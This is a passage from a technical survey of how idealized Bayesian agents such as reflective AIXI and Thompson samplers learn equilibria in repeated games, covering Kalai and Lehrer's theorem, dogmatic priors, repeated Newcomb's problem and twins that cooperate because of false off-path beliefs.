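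The post solves this by considering which players depend on which others. A *stratified* Pareto improvement for a player must make that player better off, harm no one the player depends on, and leave the actions of everyone who does not depend on the player unchanged. The two prisoners do not depend on the spectator, so its preferences can't block their cooperation. The post proves that a stratified optimum exists for any finite number of players. For infinitely many players, one may not exist, so the post instead proves that a limit of such optima exists.

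The rule is sensitive to trivial dependencies. A commenter imagines a spectator who must award an extra $10^{-10}$ units of utility to one prisoner or the other. Both prisoners now depend on the spectator, and every outcome in which they cooperate with equal probability counts as optimal again. The post's author agreed and had no solution.

These proofs concern players' policies, and connecting them to oracles has been harder. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* reports a proof that cooperative oracles exist. However, the proof that some oracle produces a given fair outcome requires each player's policy to vary continuously with the others' policies. Best replies do not meet this condition. In matching pennies, a player's best reply switches abruptly between heads and tails when the other player's probability of heads passes one half. The post considers relying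 instead on the oracle's freedom to randomize at a tie, and shows by example that this fails. If a program calls the oracle twice on a tied query and makes a certain move only when both answers are 1, it makes that move with probability $r^2$, where $r$ is the chance of each answer being 1. As $r$ varies, the program's possible policies form a curve, but the theorem needs a convex set.

*Distributed Cooperation* proposes a procedure for finding such outcomes. The players divide the space of possible outcomes into small cells and take turns ruling out the cells they like least, until one remains. The post proves that no other cell's midpoint is better for every player than the midpoint of the remaining cell. But a commenter found that comparing only midpoints can miss large improvements. A cell whose midpoint gives three players (2, 2, 3) might survive against one whose midpoint gives (100,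 100, 2.9999999), because the third player does slightly worse there, even though a point beside that second midpoint gives (100, 100, 3). The author accepted the objection and proposed to prove a weaker guarantee, that no alternative makes every player better off by more than a small amount.

Garrabrant stopped the original series so that a coauthor could write a formal paper, and later said he did not intend to return to the subject. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) suggests that a cooperative oracle would probably be the right kind for agents that treat their own actions as evidence and play against copies of themselves. Wyeth had not yet studied that case.

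## Learning through repeated play and convergence to Nash equilibrium

The agents in the coordination game and chicken know each other's programs before they play. Agents without this knowledge have to learn how the others behave by watching them. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, point out that players are in a Nash equilibrium if each predicts the others' policies correctly and replies optimally to those predictions. Game theorists call players rational if they reply optimally, but this doesn't explain why their predictions would be correct, and players who start with wrong predictions may never correct them.

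With a reflective oracle, Bayesian players who know which game they are playing learn to predict each other, and their play approaches an equilibrium. Bayesian players who don't know the game can play badly forever, but players that explore more still converge. None of these results determines which equilibrium the players reach. In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, both one-boxing and two-boxing can be stable.

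### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's, and sees every player's move after each round. It has separate beliefs about each opponent's policy, updates them by Bayes' rule, and maximizes its expected discounted payoff. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by the *discount factor* $\gamma$, so if $\gamma$ is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

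The players' beliefs must also satisfy *absolute continuity*, which means that every player must give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the policies the players actually follow. This includes events that involve the whole infinite future, such as an opponent showing heads in every round. A prior with a grain of truth satisfies this condition.

Suppose a player is certain that its opponent tosses a fair coin in each round, but the opponent always shows heads. The player gives an endless run of heads probability zero, and after a million rounds it still expects heads half the time. Now suppose the player starts with a probability of 0.001 that the opponent always shows heads. Each head doubles the odds of this hypothesis against the fair coin. After 10 rounds the two are about equally likely, and after 20 rounds the player is 99.9% sure that the opponent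 always shows heads.

Under these conditions, for every ε > 0, there is with probability one a round after which the players play *ε-like* an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This means that, apart from outcomes with a total probability of at most ε, the probabilities of the players' future moves are within a proportion ε of those in that equilibrium.

The proof begins with the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which ensures that each player's forecasts of future play become accurate. Each player then replies optimally to nearly correct forecasts, but it may still be wrong about how its opponents would respond to moves it never makes. These errors don't affect the conclusion, because there is another set of policies in which the opponents would respond to those moves as the player expects. The player believes those moves are unprofitable, so it has no reason to make them against these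 opponents. The new policies are therefore close to an equilibrium, and they produce nearly the same moves as the real ones. This step assumes that the players know their own payoffs and can see who made an unexpected move.

The theorem is therefore about how the players behave, and their policies need not be best responses to each other. Suppose two players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each nearly certain that the other would respond to a single defection by defecting forever. If one of them would actually forgive a defection, the other could gain by defecting once, but it never tries and so never finds out. Leike and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that each player's policy eventually becomes an ε-best response to the others.

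### Why the condition was hard to meet

The condition is trivially met if each player starts out certain that its opponents follow particular policies taken from an equilibrium, but then the players have nothing to learn. At the other extreme, a player can't give positive probability to every possible policy, because there are uncountably many. For years, theorists knew only small classes between these extremes, such as one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fails if tit-for-tat is included. Wyeth and colleagues note that it took 22 years to find the first rich class.

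Meanwhile, two impossibility results suggested that there might not be one. John Nachbar's papers of 1997 and 2005 concern repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player can guarantee itself more by knowing its opponent's move than by having to reveal its own. Matching pennies is such a game. Nachbar proved that in these games no class of policies can meet all of the following conditions:

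- The players learn to predict each other's actions.
- The class includes simple modifications of each of its policies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomizing policy in the class, the class also has a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the randomizing policy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

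The oracle class fails only Nachbar's condition about deterministic policies. Leike shows this with a policy that goes through a numbered list of all oracle machines. In round $t$, the policy asks the oracle what machine $t$ would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class is on this list, say at number 50. In round 50, that deterministic policy takes an action that Leike's policy is certain to avoid, so it can't serve as the deterministic substitute that the condition requires.

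Foster and Young's own result concerns simple games with payoffs changed by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. They prove that the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, a Bayesian player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. With random payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so both players make definite moves. If they could predict these moves, the losing player would switch.

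Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why this result doesn't contradict theirs. Their games must have computable payoffs, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to them. Their players' mixtures also include programs that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle has enough freedom in assigning outputs to these programs to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. But requiring computable payoffs also limits the convergence theorem. Only countably many payoffs are computable, so the theorem would almost certainly not cover a game whose payoffs were drawn from a continuous distribution.

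### Bayesian players who know the game

To apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Wyeth and colleagues construct a mixture policy $\zeta$ that each player uses as its belief about every opponent. The mixture covers every oracle-computable policy, just as reflective AIXI's mixture covers every oracle-computable environment. Each player therefore learns to predict any opponent with such a policy.

The mixture $\zeta$ is oracle-computable, so a player that knows the game and expects its opponents to play $\zeta$ faces an oracle-computable environment and has an oracle-computable optimal policy. Since $\zeta$ covers this policy and every player expects $\zeta$ from its opponents, each player has a grain of truth about the others. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in every computable repeated game of the kind they study.

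Leike and colleagues had claimed that the theorem applies to reflective oracles, but they didn't construct the class of policies or prove that it meets the conditions. They also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which Wyeth and colleagues show isn't necessary. The players must all be Bayesian, but each only has to give enough probability to the policies that the others follow. A player doesn't need to know the others' payoffs either, since it doesn't assume that they play well.

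In matching pennies, players with a discount factor close to 0 end up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic optimal policy. However, such policies are typically not oracle-computable, so the players in this class let the oracle break ties.

The players may behave quite differently from a Nash equilibrium before they converge to it. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian playing rock, paper, scissors who has seen the opponent choose rock in most of the earlier games. The Bayesian chooses paper, while the equilibrium policy would choose each move a third of the time.

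For players who know each other's programs, Wyeth and colleagues construct a subgame perfect equilibrium that requires no learning. It exists in any game whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, whether or not the game repeats. Leike and colleagues had already shown that the equilibrium policies are limit-computable if the game is computable.

### Bayesian players who do not know the game

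Reflective AIXI doesn't start out knowing that it is playing a game or that other players exist. To the agent, the rules of the game and the other players' policies form a single environment, which Leike and colleagues call its *subjective environment*. If the rules and policies are oracle-computable, so is the subjective environment, and the agent gives it positive prior probability.

For a history $h$, let $V^\pi(h)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in the true subjective environment from that point on, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $V^*(h)$ be the highest value that any policy achieves. The policy $\pi$ is an *ε-best response* after $h$ if

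$$V^*(h)-V^\pi(h)<\varepsilon$$

The players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium when all of their policies are ε-best responses.

Leike and colleagues show that two Bayesian agents can fail to reach such an equilibrium even though each has a grain of truth. In their Example 27, the agents play matching pennies repeatedly. The winner of each round receives 1 and the loser 0, and each agent sees only its own reward. Agent 1, which wins if the faces match, endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails. Agent 2, which wins if they differ, always shows heads. Agent 1 therefore wins two thirds of the rounds, but it would win every round if it always showed heads. Agent 2 would win every round if it repeated tails, tails, heads.

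Each agent's behavior is optimal under a prior that Leike and colleagues call *dogmatic*. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent follows. For every environment $\nu$ there is another environment $\rho_\nu$ that behaves just like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives it zero reward forever once it takes any other action. The dogmatic prior takes an ordinary prior, leaves each $\nu$ with a small fraction ε of its weight and moves the rest to $\rho_\nu$. If $\xi$ is the ordinary mixture and $\rho$ is the mixture of the punishing environments, the agent's new mixture is

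$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the environments $\nu$ and $\rho_\nu$ predict exactly the same percepts, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. Suppose ε is 0.1. The agent then always gives a probability of at least 90% to losing all future reward if it departs from $\pi$. Even if it would receive the highest possible reward otherwise, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most

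$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1$$

Following $\pi$ is worth about 2/3 to agent 1 and about 1/3 to agent 2. Each agent learns these values correctly because its forecasts become accurate for the policy it follows. If ε is small enough, the values stay above ε from the start, and neither agent ever changes its behavior.

The true environment still has positive probability in this example, because the dogmatic prior gives every environment at least ε times its ordinary weight. But the agents never try the actions that would reveal their mistake. An agent that knew it was playing matching pennies couldn't make this mistake. It would know that the best reply to any opponent's policy wins at least half the time on average, so no move leads to zero reward forever.

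This example rules out a general convergence theorem, but its dogmatic priors are deliberately unfavorable, and it doesn't show that Bayesian agents with more natural priors would behave this way. Leike and colleagues conclude that any useful convergence result for Bayesian agents in unknown games requires further assumptions about their priors. More generally, one wrong action may cause a permanent loss, so a Bayes-optimal agent may avoid risky actions and never learn enough to overcome the bias in its prior.

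### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* makes an agent explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent. The agent samples an environment from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, then samples again from its updated posterior.

How long the agent follows each policy depends on its discounting. If it picks a policy at time $t$, it follows that policy until the remaining rewards carry at most a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the total weight of all rewards from time $t$ onward. With a discount factor of 0.9, this takes 7 steps when $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.5 and 44 steps when it is 0.01. Since $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks toward zero, the agent follows its policies for longer and longer, which gives it time to carry out plans whose rewards come only after many steps.

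A Thompson sampler can escape the dogmatic prior. If ε is 0.1, the ordinary mixture keeps 10% of the weight while the agent follows $\pi$. A Bayes-optimal agent averages this 10% with the rest and decides that departing from $\pi$ is too risky. A Thompson sampler draws from the ordinary mixture about one time in ten, and then acts as if the environment it drew were the true one. If it departs from $\pi$ and wins another round, that win rules out every environment in which the departure brings zero reward forever.

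Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*. In every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\right]\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$. The expected difference between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero.

The comparison starts from the agent's current history, so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already lost. If the threat of zero reward is real and the agent tests it, no policy can earn any reward afterward, so the agent trivially satisfies the definition. A Bayes-optimal agent with the dogmatic prior would have avoided this outcome.

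Theorem 28 of Leike and colleagues applies this property to games. Suppose the game and all players' policies are oracle-computable, and the policies are asymptotically optimal in mean for the oracle class. Then for every ε above 0, the probability that each player's policy is an ε-best response converges to 1.

The proof relies on each player's subjective environment belonging to the oracle class, which makes the player's expected shortfall from the best achievable value go to zero. The shortfall is never negative, so a small expected shortfall means a large one is unlikely. For example, if a player's expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability of a shortfall of 0.1 or more is at most 1%.

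By Corollary 29, with a limit-computable oracle there are limit-computable policies, such as Thompson samplers, that converge in this way in every computable game. Thompson samplers don't need to know the rules, the number of other players or even that other players exist. Leike notes that they can differ in their discount functions, in when they draw new environments and in how fast they converge.

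AIXI's prior weights are unsuitable for Thompson sampling, as they are for rejection sampling. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the weights sum to less than one, so an attempt to draw an environment could fail and leave the agent without an action to take. The oracle can complete the mixture's forecasts for a Bayes-optimal agent, but a Thompson sampler needs the individual weights.

This result is stronger than Kalai and Lehrer's in that it compares each player with the best reply to the others' actual policies, so a player can't go on missing a profitable change because of a false belief. It is weaker in that it doesn't guarantee a round after which the players are always in an ε-Nash equilibrium. It only guarantees that the probability of their not being in one shrinks over time. The players also don't learn how to behave after histories that never occur, so the equilibrium is generally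 not subgame perfect.

Leike shows that two Thompson samplers playing matching pennies eventually show heads and tails about equally often most of the time. A player that randomizes evenly wins half the time against any opponent, so the best reply is always worth at least 0.5. Each player eventually comes within ε of its best reply, so its value is at least 0.5 − ε. Their values add up to 1, so neither can exceed 0.5 + ε. If one player often favored heads or tails noticeably, the other could exploit this to exceed that limit.

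### Several equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The convergence theorems are about equilibria of the repeated game, which can differ greatly from those of a single round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium for every discount factor, because a player that cooperates against an opponent who always defects gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing later.

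Cooperation can also be an equilibrium if the players retaliate. Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. If both follow this policy, each gets 2 per round. A player that defects gets 3 in the current round and at most 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;3+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which simplifies to $\gamma\ge\frac12$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 20 and defection is worth 12. With $\gamma$ at 0.4, cooperation is worth about 3.33 and defection about 3.67. The threat to retaliate is credible, because once both players have begun to defect, neither can do better by cooperating.

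Forgiving policies can also support cooperation. With these payoffs, mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium under the same condition, $\gamma\ge\frac12$. A player that defects once against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by accepting a payoff of 0 in the next round.

Leike points out that the convergence theorem doesn't imply that two Thompson samplers will learn to cooperate. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. For example, an exploratory defection can permanently end cooperation with an opponent that never forgives.

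The effect of the prior is easiest to see with Bayesian players who use the small class without tit-for-tat, in which no policy returns to cooperation after a defection. Suppose each player believes that the other will start defecting with the same probability $x$ in each round, and also assigns a small probability to the other never starting. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, cooperating for one more round is better than defecting now when $x$ is below about 25%. Two players with $x$ at 10% cooperate forever, while two with $x$ at 40% defect from the first round. Both pairs are in equilibrium and eventually predict correctly.

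Exact copies don't necessarily cooperate either, since two copies with suspicious priors both defect. If copies act deterministically, each always sees the other make the same move as itself. An agent would see the same thing if the other player's move depended directly on its own, so it can't tell from the evidence whether it faces a player like that or a separate copy of itself.

### Repeated Newcomb's problem

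Repetition also changes Newcomb's problem. The papers on convergence do not cover this case, but their definitions are enough to work it out. In each round, the predictor consults the agent's policy at the current history and fills the closed box if the policy takes only that box. Suppose the policy is deterministic, so that the prediction is correct whenever the agent follows the policy.

As with the act-only agent, considering a different action doesn't change the prediction for the current round, but it does change the history at which the predictor will consult the policy in the next round. A policy is *self-consistent* if, after every history, it is optimal in the world where the predictor consults that same policy. An agent that knows its world, including its own program, and plans in this way must follow a self-consistent policy.

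Always two-boxing is self-consistent for every discount factor. The predictor expects two-boxing after every history, so it always leaves the closed box empty. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. One-boxing in one round wouldn't improve later rounds either, because the policy would still two-box in them and the predictor would expect it to.

Now consider the policy "take one box until I have ever taken both, then always take both". As long as the agent has never taken both boxes, the closed box is full. Its options are:

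| | This round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Keep taking one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes now | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes gains 1,000 dollars now and loses 999,000 dollars in every later round. One-boxing is at least as good if

$$1{,}000\;\le\;999{,}000\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds when $\gamma\ge 0.001$. Once the agent has taken both boxes, it is in the same position as an agent that always two-boxes, so continuing to take both is optimal. The policy is therefore self-consistent whenever the discount factor is at least 0.001. The threshold is far lower than in the prisoner's dilemma because the temptation is so small compared with what the agent would lose.

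A causal planner keeps to this policy even though it would take both boxes in a one-time problem. Its choice can't affect today's closed box, but it affects later ones, because the predictor fills them after consulting the policy at a history that includes today's choice. This is an ordinary causal effect, like the effect of an action on one's reputation.

The later boxes are empty only because the policy takes both boxes after a lapse, not because the predictor is trying to punish the agent. Once the agent expects empty boxes, it has no reason to take only one. The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. A policy that takes both boxes for just one round after a lapse, then returns to one-boxing, is self-consistent if $\gamma$ is at least 1/999, because a lapse would cost the agent 999,000 dollars in the next round.

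The same program with the same utilities can therefore earn either 1,000 dollars or 1,000,000 dollars per round. If the agent already knows its world, the oracle determines which policy it follows, as in the coordination game. If the agent has to learn, the outcome also depends on its prior. Both policies are best responses by the convergence theorem's standard, which holds fixed the predictor's program, including the policy it consults. If the predictor always predicts that the agent will take both boxes, an agent that always does so earns as much as it can.

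A known last round removes the incentive to take one box. In that round, the agent has no later rewards to lose, so it takes both boxes whatever it did before, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty. Taking both boxes in the second-to-last round therefore can't reduce later rewards, so the agent takes both then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Over ten rounds without discounting, the agent earns 10,000 dollars, although always taking one box would have earned 10 million. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

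An agent that doesn't know which round will be the last can still have a reason to take one box. Suppose there is no discounting, but each round has a fixed probability of being followed by another. This probability plays the same role as the discount factor, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of another round is enough to make the one-boxing policy self-consistent.

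## What the agent believes about actions it does not take

AIXI and its relatives never treat their own action as evidence about which environment they are in, so people often call them causal decision theorists. This rule describes how the agents update their beliefs, but it doesn't determine which action they choose. That also depends on what they believe each action would lead to, and they observe the result of only the action they take. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that believes taking one box causes the closed box to be full takes one box for ordinary causal reasons. Reflective AIXI's hypothesis class contains an environment in which that belief is true, and the agent may never find out that it is in a different one.

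### Two environments with the same forecasts

Suppose reflective AIXI plays Newcomb's problem many times with a deterministic policy and learns after each round what the closed box contained. The contents have always matched its choice. At least two environments in its class are consistent with these results.

In the *predictor environment*, the program fills the closed box according to the agent's policy. In the *copying environment*, it fills the box according to the action the agent has just taken. The payoffs in dollars are:

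| Agent's policy | Action taken | Predictor environment | Copying environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 0 | 1,000,000 |

When the agent follows its policy, the two environments give identical percepts. Bayes' rule then multiplies the weights of both environments by the same number in every round, so the ratio of the weights never changes from its prior value. The environments differ only in what would happen if the agent departed from its policy, which it never does. Taking both boxes always pays 1,000 dollars more than taking one in the predictor environment, but 999,000 dollars less in the copying environment.

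The copying environment is possible only because the box is opaque, which lets the program set the contents after the agent has acted. If the box were transparent, the agent would see the contents before choosing, so the program would have to set them before it could read the action.

Very little belief in copying is enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent cares only about the current round and gives copying a probability of $c$. In every other environment it considers, the contents don't depend on the present action. One-boxing then gains 999,000 dollars with probability $c$ and loses 1,000 dollars otherwise, so it is better when

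$$999{,}000\,c > 1{,}000\,(1-c), \quad\text{that is,}\quad c>0.001$$

An agent that assigns 99.8% probability to facing a real predictor and 0.2% to copying takes one box. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the agent earns a million dollars per round. An agent with $c = 0.0005$ takes both boxes and earns a thousand. Both agents use the same decision rule and give the true environment positive probability, and neither ever sees evidence that would change its belief about copying.

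### Twins that cooperate because of a false belief

Meulemans and colleagues work out such a case for the twin prisoner's dilemma in their Example 4.26. Two identical Bayesian agents play the game repeatedly with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their discount factor is 0, so each cares only about the current round and has no reason to cooperate to protect its reputation. After each round, each agent sees the other's move and its own reward.

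The agents are *decoupled*, meaning that they hold beliefs about their environment but not about themselves, and they update those beliefs only on percepts. Each agent gives a prior probability of $\alpha$ to the copying environment, in which the other player always makes the same move as the agent. It divides the remaining $1-\alpha$ among deterministic policies that an independent opponent might follow. Such an opponent can react to earlier rounds but not to the agent's current move.

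If the other player is independent, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, whatever that player does. If the environment copies the agent, cooperating raises the payoff from 1 to 2. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks copying is more likely than not.

Both agents have the same beliefs and break ties the same way, so they always make the same move. The copying environment predicted every one of these matches with certainty. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that an independent opponent would have defected in each of the first $k$ rounds, given that the agent did so too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the odds in favor of copying are

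$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

and the agent cooperates once they exceed 1. This is equivalent to the condition $\alpha>m_k/(1+m_k)$ that Meulemans and colleagues derive. Since $m_0$ is 1, an agent cooperates from the first round only if $\alpha$ is above one half. Otherwise it defects, and each further defection by the other player rules out the independent opponents that would have cooperated by then. As $m_k$ falls, the odds of copying rise.

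They may not rise far enough, because some independent opponents would defect forever. Suppose these make up a fifth of the prior over independent opponents, and that in each round half of the other remaining opponents would cooperate for the first time. Then $m_k=0.2+0.8\times 2^{-k}$, and the odds develop as follows:

| Mutual defections so far | $m_k$ | Odds of copying, $\alpha=0.1$ | Odds of copying, $\alpha=0.2$ |
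|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the odds never reach 1 and the twins defect forever. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, they cooperate once $m_k$ is below 0.25. After four rounds the two actions are tied, so the agents defect in round 5 if they break ties that way. Both cooperate in round 6.

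That round greatly strengthens the false belief. Independent opponents that would defect five times and then cooperate have a total weight of only 0.0125 in this example, so the odds of copying jump from 1.11 to 20. From then on each agent is at least 95% sure that its own move determines the other's, and it cooperates forever. It still gives some probability to the other player's real policy, "defect five times, then cooperate", but no later round favors that policy over copying. The agent correctly forecasts what will actually happen, as the learning theorem guarantees.

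Neither agent's policy is a best reply to the other's actual policy. An agent that defected in round 7 while the other cooperated would get 3 instead of 2. The two are in a *subjective Nash equilibrium*, which Kalai and Lehrer introduced in 1993. Each player's policy is optimal under its own beliefs, which assign the right probabilities to everything that happens on-path but may be wrong about everything else.

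This outcome does not arise in Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem because its players know that the other player moves independently in each round. They therefore assign copying a probability of zero, and twins with a discount factor of 0 always defect. Reflective AIXI starts without that knowledge, so it also considers environments in which the "other player" is part of a machine that the agent operates.

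According to Meulemans and colleagues, belief in copying is causally incorrect because the opponent is a separate agent. Their judgment concerns what would happen if one twin acted differently and the other did not. This never happens with deterministic twins, so someone who knows how the game works can make the judgment, but the twins can't learn it by playing. An EDT agent could cooperate without this mistake, because it would treat its move as evidence about a separate twin and not as the cause of the twin's move.

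### How probable copying should be

The outcome depends on $\alpha$, and Meulemans and colleagues doubt that a large value is justified for decoupled agents. They call the copying environment ad hoc. They see a better case for a large $\alpha$ when agents also model themselves, based on Occam's razor. A program for a world with two identical agents needs to describe the agent only once, so it is roughly half as long as a program for a world with two different agents of similar complexity.

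A decoupled agent gets no such saving in program length, because its hypotheses describe only its environment. A program that represents its twin must contain the twin's entire source code, while the copying environment needs only an instruction to repeat the agent's last action and a table of payoffs. If the copying program takes 50 bits and the program with the twin takes 300, AIXI's prior makes copying $2^{250}$ times as probable as the truth. The prior depends only on program length, so copying keeps this advantage even if it is an ad hoc account of another agent.

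Copying also competes with an environment in which the other player always defects. That environment's program is very short too, perhaps shorter than copying's, because it doesn't have to use the agent's action. If the two programs are equally long, copying can never become more probable than all its alternatives combined, and the twins defect forever. In Newcomb's problem, copying needs odds of only 1 to 999, so if it has a single serious alternative, its program can be nine bits longer than the alternative's, which gives odds of 1 to 512. With ten extra bits, the odds are 1 to 1,024 and the agent takes both boxes. The same agent might therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and defect against its twin.

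People in early online debates about AIXI disagreed about what it would do in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason. Some argued that an experienced AIXI would have learned that the world follows regular physical laws, and that sealed boxes don't fill or empty when someone makes a choice. A program in which AIXI's action fills the box would need an exception to those laws, which would make it longer and leave it with little weight. They concluded that AIXI would take both boxes.

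Others replied that the exception takes a fixed number of bits to describe, which a modest amount of evidence can outweigh. AIXI also has no built-in notion of its own body. It learns that its actions move a robot arm because the arm moves whenever it sends a certain signal, and it could learn in the same way that its actions fill a box.

This reply is only partly right, because evidence can favor the copying hypothesis only over hypotheses that forecast less well. A hypothesis that treats the contents as a coin toss unrelated to the choice gives each match a probability of one half. Ten matches reduce its odds against copying by a factor of 1,024, which offsets ten extra bits of length in the copying hypothesis. A hypothesis with a real predictor forecasts the matches as well as copying does, so its odds against copying stay the same however many matches the agent sees. Experience can therefore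 convince AIXI that its choice and the contents are connected, but it can't show whether the contents are copied from the choice or predicted.

Evidence from outside the agent's own rounds can help with that. One participant imagined AIXI watching the predictor fill the boxes of a thousand other players, then watching those players choose. These observations rule out every program in which boxes generally fill after the choice. The copying programs that remain must treat AIXI's own box as a special case, which makes them longer. AIXI may still take one box if the special case adds five bits, but it takes both if the special case adds fifteen.

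Several participants concluded that AIXI's choice depends on its history and on the programming language used to define its prior. The calculation above supports this conclusion. Changing the language can easily change the relative length of two programs by more than ten bits, and AIXI's definition gives no basis for choosing one language over another.

One objection is that an agent that believes in copying is solving a different and much easier problem than Newcomb's, which stipulates that the agent knows the contents are already fixed. This is a fair point in the philosophical debate, where the agent's knowledge is part of the story. But a learning agent can acquire that knowledge only from its prior and its percepts, and in the repeated problem its percepts may be equally compatible with copying and with fixed contents.

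### What exploration can reveal

An agent could tell the two environments apart by taking an action that the predictor didn't expect. Suppose it normally takes one box, but a random device makes it take both in 1% of rounds. The predictor fills the box according to the action that the policy takes 99% of the time, so when the agent takes both boxes, it finds $1,001,000. The probability that this happens at least once in the first 500 rounds is more than 99%. The copying environment gave this result a probability of zero, so its weight then drops to zero and stays there.

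Environments that copy the agent's action imperfectly do little better. If an environment matches the action 99% of the time, each mismatch reduces its odds relative to the predictor environment by a factor of about 100.

An agent that cares only about the current round loses money when it gives up the false belief that its action affects the closed box's contents. It then takes both boxes whenever its random device allows. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent's usual income falls from a million dollars per round to a thousand. A more patient agent might keep taking one box to influence later predictions, as in the repeated problem described earlier.

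Exploration that the predictor can foresee does not change the odds between the two environments. An agent might try the other action in every hundredth round, or whenever a pseudorandom number generator in its source code produces a certain value. A predictor that knows the program also predicts these rounds correctly, so the contents still match the action every time.

The same applies to deliberate experiments. Bayes-optimal agents explore when they expect the information to gain them more reward than exploring loses. Suppose a deterministic agent that has always taken both boxes decides to take one, to see whether the closed box is then full. The predictor consults the agent's policy, which includes this decision, so it fills the box. The agent finds a million dollars, the same result that copying would produce. The experiment rules out an environment in which the box is always empty,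 but not the one with a predictor.

If the agent's choice is truly random, an environment that always matches it must read the action itself, which makes it a copying environment. Copying is therefore the only way to represent a perfect predictor of random choices in this framework, so it isn't a mistake in that case.

### Twins that explore independently

Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling as a remedy for false off-path beliefs. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson samplers approach equilibrium. Neither group applies Thompson sampling to the twins above, but the result of doing so follows from a short argument.

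Suppose both twins are Thompson samplers that randomize independently and draw a new hypothesis each round. A twin cooperates if it draws the copying environment and defects if it draws any independent opponent, since only the current round matters. If $p$ is the probability they currently assign to copying, each cooperates with probability $p$, independently of the other, so their moves differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, this is 32% in the first round. Once their moves differ, both twins see this and permanently rule out copying.

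As long as the twins' class includes the true hypothesis, that the other player is an independent sampler, their moves eventually differ with probability one. Copying predicts every match with certainty, so matches never push $p$ below its starting value of 0.2. But $p$ also can't approach 1 fast enough for the twins to keep matching forever. If both were almost certain to cooperate in every round, the true hypothesis would predict the matches nearly as well as copying does. It would therefore keep a share of the probability, and each twin would sometimes draw it and defect.

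If their other hypotheses all describe independent opponents, both twins defect from then on and get 1 per round. The Bayes-optimal twins with the same prior cooperate from round 6 and get 2 per round.

The full oracle class also contains endless variations on copying, such as an environment that starts to copy only in round 1,000, and refuting one does not refute the others. The theorem of Leike and colleagues covers these too. In the long run, each sampler probably plays close to a best reply to the other's actual policy, and if the samplers give almost no weight to later rounds, the best reply is to defect.

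The result depends on the coins being independent. If the twins ran the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed, they would draw the same hypothesis in every round and always make the same move. They would cooperate whenever they drew the copying hypothesis, and neither would ever see evidence against it.

### Any deterministic behavior can be optimal under some beliefs

The belief in copying is one of many false beliefs that play never contradicts. Meulemans and colleagues show (Proposition 4.29) that for any environment with several agents and any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs for the agents under which these policies form a subjective Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them.

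The proof builds each agent's beliefs from a mixture of three parts, with a small number ε that shrinks toward zero:

$$\rho_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2)\,\mu^\pi+\varepsilon\,\lambda_{\text{dogmatic}}+\varepsilon^2\,\lambda_{\text{random}}$$

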